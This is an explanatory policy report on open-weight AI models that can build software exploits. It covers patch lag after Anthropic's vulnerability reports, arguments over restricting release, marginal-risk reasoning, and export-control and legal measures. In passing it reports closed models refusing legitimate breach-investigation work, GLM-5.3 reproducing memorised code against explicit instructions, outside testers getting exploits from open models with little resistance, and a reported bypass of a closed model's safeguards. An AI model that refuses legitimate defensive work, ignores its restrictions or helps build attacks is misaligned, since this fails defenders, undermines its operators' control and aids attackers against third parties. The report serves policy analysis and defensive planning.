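
Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Less than five months later, the weights of GLM-5.3, which built attacks about as often as Mythos Preview, were public. Defenders with early access had that long to get flaws repaired.

Of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 22 May, between 97 (6%) and 629 (39%) had a known fix by 2 November. The upper figure is an overestimate because it includes fixes for flaws reported after 22 May.

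Lbath and colleagues split the 629 fixes by type of report. Of these, 165 were for findings that Anthropic had sent directly, without outside review. Anthropic had sent 1,129 such reports by May, so at most 15% of those had a known fix. The other 464 fixes were for reviewed findings. Anthropic had reported 467 of these by May, and projects could have fixed nearly all of them or only a minority.

At least 967 of the May reports still had no known fix when GLM-5.3 had been public for about two months, so for most of the group the head start ended before any known fix. Fewer than 967 flaws may have been both dangerous and open to attack, because some of the reports were wrong or minor and Anthropic does not hear of every fix. A model that can exploit a flaw as well as Mythos Preview may also fail to find it. Running GLM-5.3 on the same projects and counting how many of the reported flaws it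 finds would give a much better estimate of the danger. The count of 967 also understates the danger in one way, because it treats a flaw as fixed once the fix is upstream, before any user has installed it.

Commercial software has only slightly more time to spare. Vendors that receive reports through the Zero Day Initiative have taken a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix in every year since 2016. Organisations then took an average of 74 days to repair serious known flaws. Together, that is 170 to 193 days, or about six months, which would use up most or all of a lag of four to seven months. The sum is rough because it combines a median and an average from different groups, and it excludes the time needed to find the flaw.

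Chrome shows that a well-staffed project can fix flaws and get the fixes to users well within the lag. In 2026, it fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, or 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system. Automatic updates then deliver the fixes to most users without anyone having to act.

### Use by attackers and defenders

Attackers have installed open-weight models on cloud systems they broke into, according to reports that the Japanese institute cites. The victim then pays for the computing, and no AI company sees the requests. Lbath and colleagues confirmed that attackers have used agents built on language models, but found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to them.

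Adrian Sanabria, who writes about defensive security, saw good evidence in September that criminals used AI to write phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of attacks. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) found little sign that AI-made zero-days were becoming normal, probably because years-old flaws still work well enough.

Official records do not settle how often attackers use open-weight models either. Among flaws that attackers exploited within 90 days, the median time from publication to listing in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws has been two to five days every year since 2022. The latest figures cover flaws published up to mid-July 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed. Nobody monitors private copies of open-weight models, so the shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that attackers rarely use them.

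Defenders have less reason to hide which models they use. Axios reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models declined to help. Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro for the same reason when testing the OCaml flaw. Security work often looks like an attack to a model's safeguards because both involve the same code and techniques.

Graphistry and the code-scanning company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models in their security tests, at about half the cost. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that some organisations cannot easily send their code, logs or vulnerability reports outside their own systems. An open-weight model can run offline, and its developer cannot change or discontinue it. Models small enough for a home computer take longer to catch up with the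 leading models. In 2025 they matched the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Z.ai also offers free scans to open-source maintainers, which may help them or add to their triage work.

Whoever runs an open-weight model has to do the monitoring that the company behind a closed model would do. In one of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code despite explicit instructions not to. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model follows its restrictions before giving it wider access to their systems.

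## The arguments over restricting open release

Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro now that their weights are public, so the argument over open release is about future models. Few people in the debate want a general ban. Those who favour limits mostly propose safety tests before release, a delay while defenders repair their software, or release in stages. Their opponents think such limits would hold back defenders more than attackers.

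### What restriction could prevent

The simplest argument for restriction is that nobody can undo a release. For example, researchers found most of the exposed control panels for the attack framework Artex only after its code had disappeared from GitHub. But this matters less if the danger fades. Meta's Llama models of 2024 can't be recalled either, and few people worry about them now because newer tools do far more. A release does lasting harm mainly where flaws stay unrepaired for years, as on old routers and in abandoned software.

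Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and some models have weak safeguards to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to build attacks. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards had significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but noted that defenders can benefit from the model too.

Supporters of open release reply that the safeguards on closed models also fail, and that they get in the way of honest users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after the company was hacked in July 2026. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse, and commercial models refused requests that contained real attack commands. Running the model on its own machines also kept the evidence private. Hugging Face still recommended that hosted models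 keep their safeguards, and it advised security teams to have a vetted model of their own in reserve.

A third argument is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and one scan with a certain model has a 50% chance of finding each. A defender who scans ten times will miss almost nothing:

100 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.1 flaws missed

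If the project fixes everything it found, an attacker who later runs one scan with the same model has about a 5% chance of finding anything. But if the project has time to fix only 90 of the flaws, ten remain, and the attacker's chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%

Defenders can therefore find flaws before attackers do and still be attacked before they repair them. The example exaggerates the attacker's advantage, since one flaw is often not enough. Browsers, for instance, confine the code they run, so an attacker may need to combine several flaws. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) nevertheless reports that experts in an early poll by Potter and colleagues (2025) leaned towards the view that attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

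The last argument for restriction is that a delay gives defenders time to catch up on repairs. OpenAI made this argument on 21 October 2026 in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes "a defender's window" before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's researchers had written that models comparable to Mythos Preview had already arrived. The two companies can both be right, because each stronger closed model opens a new window. Whether defenders can use that window depends on how fast they fix vulnerabilities.

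### What openness could provide

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argued on 1 July for wide access to both kinds of model. He argued that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He also argued that defenders have more to gain from AI, because skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, while defenders who are losing have a strong reason to adopt it.

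Defenders' numbers help less than Saxe suggests because defenders are spread over many targets. Millions of organisations run curl, but seven people handle its security reports. The argument about skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled ones, who gain most from a model that does the difficult work for them. Saxe wrote that "the sky is not falling" and noted that attackers had mostly used AI to improve old methods. Most of the evidence still fits that description of attackers' methods, but Britain's NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

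Cheap models also matter to people the closed companies leave out. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) that attackers and wealthy defenders can afford AI searches for vulnerabilities, while many maintainers cannot and have to deal with everyone else's findings. Project Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large American firms, and Mosk concluded that restricted access had created an imbalance in software security between countries. Open weights reduce this imbalance but do not remove it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running its Kimi K3 model, according to Commey, so a small project or a hospital in a poor country would have to rent access.

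Depending on a few companies is risky even for defenders who have access to their models. On 12 June 2026, Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards in Anthropic's Fable model. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the government then barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models because the rule was too complicated to apply. The withdrawal was temporary, but a defender in the middle of a repair would have lost the tool without warning. Keeping a slightly weaker open-weight model as a backup would reduce this risk without requiring anyone to publish the strongest model.

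Openness also lets outsiders examine a model without its developer's permission. Irregular, for example, discovered that GLM-5.3 was reproducing memorised code. But outsiders can also study closed models with the developer's cooperation, as AISI does. Inspection does not by itself make anyone safer, because researchers who find that a published model helps attackers can only warn people.

Another argument against restriction is that rivals will release such models anyway. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as a sign that they no longer thought these capabilities could be confined to well-meaning users. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial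 for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights at home would give other countries the lead in open models. Saxe fears that if American companies stop publishing strong models, much of the democratic world may run its servers with models that China indirectly controls, and considers this a greater danger than the help that open models give attackers.

This argument is strong against a restriction that only one country adopts but weaker against an agreement between governments, because China may not keep releasing its best models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. Saxe doubts that the two governments could cooperate, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks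 limited cooperation may be possible where both face the same danger.

### Positions and commercial interests

The two sides argued publicly in late July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 led some American officials to consider restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control or trace the copies. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed the letter.

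Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, along with tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs. Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders, saying the opposite seemed at least as likely and that tests should decide the question.

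Both sides have money at stake.

| Organisation | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells chips, and wider use of AI raises demand for them |
| Microsoft | Signed | Rents out computers that can run open models, but also sells its own closed ones |
| Meta and Mistral | Signed | Already publish model weights |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed after the first day | Earn money mainly from closed models, though both also publish some weights |
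| Anthropic | Declined, and asked for mandatory tests | Sells only closed models |
| Linux Foundation | Signed | Receives money from several of these companies and maintains a licence for open models |

Shepard (2026), in Fortune, pointed out that Nvidia has an interest in selling chips. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the three leading sellers of closed models, none of which signed at first, would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed within days, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Signing committed them to little, since the letter does not require anyone to publish a model. Eight of Glasswing's eleven launch partners also signed, so most of the companies with early access to Mythos Preview also wanted open models.

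The law firm Mishcon de Reya questioned Anthropic's motives. It argued that Anthropic sells to the American government, so its warnings about China amount to a claim that these capabilities are dangerous in the wrong state's hands. The firm thought this might be sound American policy but "not a safety argument". That criticism applies better to the chip controls than to the tests, which would also cover Anthropic's own models.

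Commercial interests can distort judgement in either direction. Commey notes that a company selling closed access may restrict a model too much, because it keeps the revenue while others go without the repairs that excluded defenders would have made. A company that gains from openness may release too much, because other people suffer the resulting attacks.

Among open-source organisations, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and WordPress.org signed the letter. According to Tom's Hardware, the Linux Foundation looks after the licence under which Nvidia published a large model in June. The Apache Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative are not listed as signatories, but that does not show they disagree, because many organisations do not sign such letters.

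Individual maintainers have argued more about reports and embargoes than about weights, but the oss-security debate over how easily others can repeat an AI search also matters to the question of open release. If Willy Tarreau is right that a small model will eventually find the same flaws, withholding strong models would protect very little. The tests of late 2026 support his claim for flaws that a model can find in a few attempts, but long intrusions still need a strong model.

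Some researchers want something between open and closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, in which the developer widens access in steps as evidence of safety accumulates. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes deciding, for each level of capability, whether release is safe under current conditions. Both proposals are weakest at the last step, when the weights are released. Z.ai announced a tiered rollout that would keep GLM-5.3's most sensitive attack features for vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. After the weights came out, outside testers got the model to build working attacks with little or no resistance.

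### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A dangerous model can add none if attackers already have something as good. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) turned this idea into a method. An assessor names a specific threat, describes the tools attackers already have and the defences already in place, and looks for evidence of added harm. The assessor also considers how easily people could defend against the new danger and states what remains uncertain.

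Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox gives enough detail to try the method on a real case.

| Step | GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
| Threat | A criminal uses a published security fix to attack people who have not yet received the update |
| Existing tools | Skilled attack developers, weaker open models, closed models that may refuse or suspend the user, stolen passwords and phishing |
| Existing defences | Automatic updates, a short gap between fix and release, and the need to lure the victim to a website |
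| Added harm | A working attack for about $1,000, available to people who could not have built one themselves |

The added capability is clear, but how much harm it would cause is uncertain because nobody knows how many criminals would use it. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers take the cheapest reliable path. They cite a 2025 Verizon report in which 20% of breaches began with exploited flaws, 22% with stolen or misused credentials and 16% with phishing. A model that makes browser attacks cheaper may mainly lead criminals to switch methods, in which case the number of victims would rise by less than the number of browser attacks.

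The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what an assessor compares it with. GLM-5.3 added no new capability compared with Mythos 5, but most criminals could not use Mythos 5. For them, the fair comparison is with GLM-5.2, which was much worse at building browser attacks. By the same reasoning, another model as capable as GLM-5.3 would add little risk, because GLM-5.3 is already public.

This reasoning can justify any number of releases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raises the expected damage by 10%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, yet the total rises by a factor of 2.6 (1.1^10). Comparing each release with the risk at a fixed date, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the trend.

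Few assessors make either comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It recommends the most intensive checks for any open model that surpasses the best closed models, and new tests whenever a developer changes a model's training or adds tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open weights add compared with closed weights.

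### What has changed since 2024

Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to automated vulnerability searches and found little evidence that open models added to the risk. That judgement was reasonable in early 2024, before agents could plan a whole search. It no longer holds for open models that find unknown flaws, build browser attacks and complete simulated intrusions.

AI models appear to have improved quickly at attacking software. Pesoli and colleagues report that in early 2026 Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Claude Opus 4.6 attack Firefox, and got two crude attacks that worked only with security features removed. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 could attack real Firefox releases, though it worked from published fixes.

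*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. Glasswing and the free scanning services have since tested the second claim. They show that selected defenders can benefit from a model whose weights stay private, but the company chooses who takes part and a government can end access overnight.

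In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open-weight models yet, because the evidence did not justify a decision either way, but to monitor them and be ready to act if the evidence changed. At that time Meta, an American company, published some of the strongest open models. In 2026 the strongest came from China, so regulating American developers would have much less effect on them.

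The cost of running a large model has also become a weaker obstacle. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 post in Nathan Lambert's open-model newsletter Interconnects, guessed that a model on the scale of Mythos would need about a hundred high-end processors costing $10,000 a day, which would keep it from most people. That may be right for someone who runs the whole system, but many users can share one and pay only for what they use. AISI's successful network attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each.

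### Open code and open weights

The letter's signatories compared open weights with open-source software, whose history they said shows that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The comparison holds for some purposes. An organisation that runs a model itself can test it on its own data, keep using a version it trusts and change suppliers, much as it can with curl. Researchers can also examine the model for hidden behaviour.

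Publishing a fix doesn't prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because the people who would have to install it are not the people at risk. A flaw in curl endangers curl's own users, so they want the corrected version. When an open-weight model helps criminals, it endangers strangers whose software the criminals attack. The developer can publish a safer version, but the criminals have no reason to install it. CFG, a European think tank, makes the related point that community review generally makes open code safer, while open weights let users remove a model's protections.

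Publishing code lets its users repair it, but a capable open-weight model is more like a fuzzer than a library because anyone can use it on other people's code. Programmers have published good fuzzers for years, and both attackers and defenders can use them. Publishing them probably helped defenders on balance, partly because of Google's free OSS-Fuzz service. But turning a crash found by a fuzzer into an attack used to take rare skill, and models such as GLM-5.3 can now do some of that work.

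The history of fuzzing therefore supports open release only if someone runs the tool for projects that cannot run it themselves, and if attacks remain much harder to build than fixes. Defenders can meet the first condition with money and engineers. The second condition is less safe to assume now than it was in 2024.

### Whether a delay helps when repairs are slow

Commey's model shows what a delay has to achieve. A developer gives selected defenders a model early and publishes it after a time τ. Defenders finish a repair at an average rate of μ per year, and attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere, by theft or from a rival, at a rate of λ per year. The chance that the repair is in place before either event is:

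μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Anthropic's figures give a rough value for μ. Of the flaws it had reported by 22 May, projects had fixed at most 39% after another 164 days. A constant repair rate of about 1.1 a year, or an average of 11 months per repair, would produce that share. For attackers, the table uses Commey's illustrative value of λ, 0.95 a year.

| Average repair time | Delay of 14 days | Delay of 5 months | Delay of 10 months |
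|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 4% | 31% | 44% |
| 5.5 months | 8% | 51% | 65% |
| 2.7 months | 15% | 73% | 81% |

With slow repairs and a five-month delay, the chance of success is 31%. Doubling the delay raises it to 44%, while doubling the speed of repair raises it to 51%. With slow repairs, even an unlimited delay would protect only 54% of the flaws, because attackers would eventually get a comparable model from someone else. These figures leave out the time users take to install a fix.

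Z.ai's two-week delay was far too short by this measure. Between May and November, projects fixed about 3.2 of the flaws Anthropic reported each day. At that rate, two weeks would be enough to fix about 45 of the 2,436 flaws Z.ai had listed. Fixing all of them would take about two years, and fixing only the 1,097 of medium severity or higher would take 11 months. The work could go much faster than this, because the flaws belong to different projects that can work at the same time. Still, the delay was useful mainly for testing the model, and for repairing a few of the worst flaws if maintainers knew which ones those were.

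Slow repairs also weaken the case for openness. If people already find more flaws than maintainers can fix, extra searchers add little except duplicate reports. Open models help more when they draft patches, adapt fixes to older versions or check reports, but maintainers still have to review the results.

A delay is most useful when someone funds repairs during it. Commey suggests tying release to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source components, as well as a date. This would stop a company from calling a delay a head start when nobody has used it to make repairs. But it could also let slow projects block release, so a workable rule would need a final date and help for projects that are behind.

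Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a great deal when Commey widened or narrowed the assumptions. Commey assumes that default safeguards deter between 30% and 85% of casual misuse. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro hardly refused anything in outside tests, so their release looks more like open release with minimal restrictions.

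### Disagreements over facts and over values

Several of these disputes would end if somebody collected the right evidence.

| Disputed question | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Can open models find the flaws that defenders have not yet fixed? | Run the models on the same code without hints, and compare the results with private lists of unfixed flaws |
| How soon do attackers get a substitute for a withheld model? | Date the first criminal use of each capability, including through theft and resold access |
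| Do removable safeguards deter casual attackers? | Give unskilled testers the same model with and without safeguards |
| Does wide access produce repairs? | Count the fixes that maintainers accept from people who had no access to the best closed models |

In early autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the expensive period of repair ahead.

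The events of September and October do not settle the argument over restricting open release. GLM-5.3 came out after Glasswing's partners had spent nearly five months repairing their software, so the calm in September shows little about what would have happened if it had come out in April. The October wave consisted largely of disclosures, which can mean that defenders found the flaws first.

Better data would not settle every disagreement about restricting open release. Two people could agree that a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and will certainly save thousands of small organisations money, and still disagree about whether to allow it. Someone who gives special weight to irreversible losses will refuse, while someone who adds up expected harms and benefits may accept. They may also disagree about whose losses count. A government may value its own citizens' safety above access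 to a cheap model for a foreign hospital, which has no say in the government's decision.

Some supporters of open weights would accept a somewhat higher risk of attack to prevent any company or government from deciding who may use an important technology. They consider exclusion a harm in itself. Supporters of restriction may reply that people whose hospital shuts down after an attack did not agree to that risk.

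The July exchange was largely about who has to prove their case while the evidence is incomplete. The letter's signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", so developers could release a model until someone showed harm. That rule will sometimes allow harm that nobody can reverse. Amodei wanted capable models to pass tests before release, which will sometimes needlessly keep a useful model from defenders.

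## Laws and release rules that could restrict open weights

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer or a government can test the model, delay its release, change it or keep it private. They can control little after release, so most rules that could work apply either before release or to the computers people use to run the model.

| Measure | Who acts, and when | What it can stop | How people can avoid it |
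|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The developer or a government institute, once a model is ready | Publication of a model that proves dangerous | Test half-heartedly, or publish from a country without the rule |
| Delayed or staged release | The developer, after a worrying test | Misuse while defenders make repairs | Use a rival's model or steal the weights |
| Filtered training data | The developer, before training | Some specialised attack skills | Train the published model further |
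| Export controls | A government, before weights or access go abroad | Transfers by companies it can punish | Develop the model elsewhere, or copy weights that are already public |
| Limits on computing or hosting | Governments and cloud companies, when someone buys or rents processors | Some training, and misuse on rented machines | Smuggle chips, use foreign hosts or break into cloud accounts |
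| Liability | Courts, after harm | Careless releases by companies with money to lose | Publish anonymously or from abroad |

### Tests and staged release

Testing a model protects people only if a bad result changes what the developer does, and some developers have promised in advance that it will. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 committed the company not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause certain disasters, including the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could patch them. The promise was voluntary, and Meta could change it.

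Before OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as good at hacking as its researchers could make it, and judged that even this copy stayed below the company's "High" risk level. This test suits open weights because anyone, including attackers, can retrain the published version. But the result depends on how much effort the testers put in. For example, GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench rose more than tenfold when Japanese testers changed the software around the model.

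Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a developer holding back open weights because of hacking. Moonshot filtered some hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot waited eleven days between announcing the earlier Kimi K3 on 16 July and publishing its weights, but the gap alone does not show that security was the reason. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests but did not single out hacking. No developer seems to have announced cancelling an open release because of a model's hacking skills, though a company could cancel one quietly.

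OpenAI used a staged release in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake text. For a model that finds software flaws, it makes more sense to stage the release by user group than by model size. Vetted defenders could have it first, then customers of a monitored service, and then the public.

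A rule requiring developers to filter training data would be hard to enforce. Developers of open-weight models seldom publish that data, so inspectors would need access to their records. Inspectors would also have to decide which material counts as dangerous.

### Where American export controls can reach

American export controls require companies to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An export control can work only if someone still holds the item and can refuse to transfer it.

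Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it harder to train strong models there, open or closed. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the restrictions have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

Export controls can also cover private weights, since their owner can keep them in the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the rule excluded open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The legal website Lawfare reported that President Trump rescinded the rule on returning to office, while the analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing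 it.

The government first enforced a control on access to a model on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models. The department then authorised access for selected partners and later lifted the restrictions (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

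The letter's legal basis is open to challenge. A Harvard Law Review blog essay says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The letter worked in practice because Anthropic could switch the models off. A company that had already published its weights could only have taken down its own download page.

Publication is the hardest step to control. American export rules generally exclude software that anyone can already obtain, so a licence requirement would have to apply before a developer uploads the weights. That requirement might conflict with free speech rights. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled against licensing the publication of encryption source code, although the court later withdrew the ruling. Weights have a weaker claim to protection because people cannot read them as they read code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating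 AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should still include free-speech protections, which normally include a quick decision and a right to go to court.

The US government can also punish foreign developers. American firms need a licence to sell controlled goods to any organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. By 21 October, China's commerce ministry was objecting to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Sanctions can deprive a developer of chips and customers and so slow its next model. They don't affect the copies people already have, and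 attackers have no reason to comply with them.

### China's draft controls

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights. It did not block DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials saw no unacceptable risk in them. Open models have brought Chinese companies users, investors and skilled staff, and they undercut the prices of American rivals. They also suit companies that lack enough chips to serve every customer themselves.

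In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, and some observers took this as a commitment to open weights. Webster disagrees, because the next point in Xi's speech was about security and control. Chinese law likewise emphasizes development and security equally, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, since the state already watches its domestic internet closely, and sees cyberattacks on Chinese interests as a likelier trigger. When Webster wrote this in August, American and British testers still rated Kimi K3 significantly behind the frontier in hacking. AISI has since found Kimi K3's successor comparable to Mythos 5.

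On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the ban would cover the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code, while AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need an export licence.

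Large models would be restricted if they meet any one of three conditions: they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, they have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or they rank in the world's top ten on major public evaluations at the time of export. The ranking condition is useful because size is a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is under the limit, but 荣 counts it among the top ten.

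Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the ministry's explanation of how the controls would apply.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through a website, an app or an interface for other programs | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Has already made the technology public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |
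| Publishes a new restricted model | Within the controls, but eligible for automatic licensing |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Within the controls, but eligible for easier licensing |
| Otherwise installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Within the controls |

The line makes sense for security because a company can monitor a hosted service and cut off its customers. But automatic licensing only ensures that officials know about a release. The draft would seriously restrict open weights only if officials refused licences for models that are good at finding flaws. A general-purpose model with that skill might also count as restricted vulnerability-discovery technology, in which case even a small one would need a licence.

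Under one part of the plan, companies have had to register before exporting a listed technology since 16 October. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Registration is not a licence, and strong open releases have continued, with Moonshot publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The ministry had not published a final catalogue by 28 October, when Token Runner checked, and public comments on the draft were due by 15 November.

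### Open models in European and American law

The EU AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence does not have to prepare some of the technical documents that closed developers owe to regulators and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

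The Act applies to foreign developers who offer models in the EU, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, though this does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Some developers exclude Europe from their licences, as Meta did with Llama 4. This kept law-abiding European companies from using the model but would have done little to deter criminals.

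California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It covers open-weight models because its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not require approval before release.

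SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. An attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight can qualify if it could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Models usually help a person find flaws, and that use does not clearly meet the definition.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take a similar approach from the start of 2027. New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These requirements produce information about open models but don't forbid anyone to publish them.

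Federal policy is less settled. In August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The administration later set up a voluntary government review of models before release, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asked how voluntary it was after the June letter to Anthropic. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the administration's framework a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, even though the government had not published it and outsiders did not know which models it covered. That uncertainty is harder on open developers because they lose control of a model once they release it, while a closed developer can still change its service if officials object.

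### Computing, hosting and liability

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects people to get round any single point of control, so it suggests several layers, including limits tied to the computing used for training and control over access to running models. Access control has some promise for open weights, because the largest models need dozens of specialised processors, which most users have to rent. Cloud companies could verify customers who run such a model and suspend those who attack others.

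Cloud companies would struggle to tell an attack from an authorised test, a problem that sellers of closed models already have. Criminals who run models on hacked cloud systems would also avoid the check, because the account belongs to the victim. The control weakens over time as smaller models, which people can run on their own machines, catch up with larger ones.

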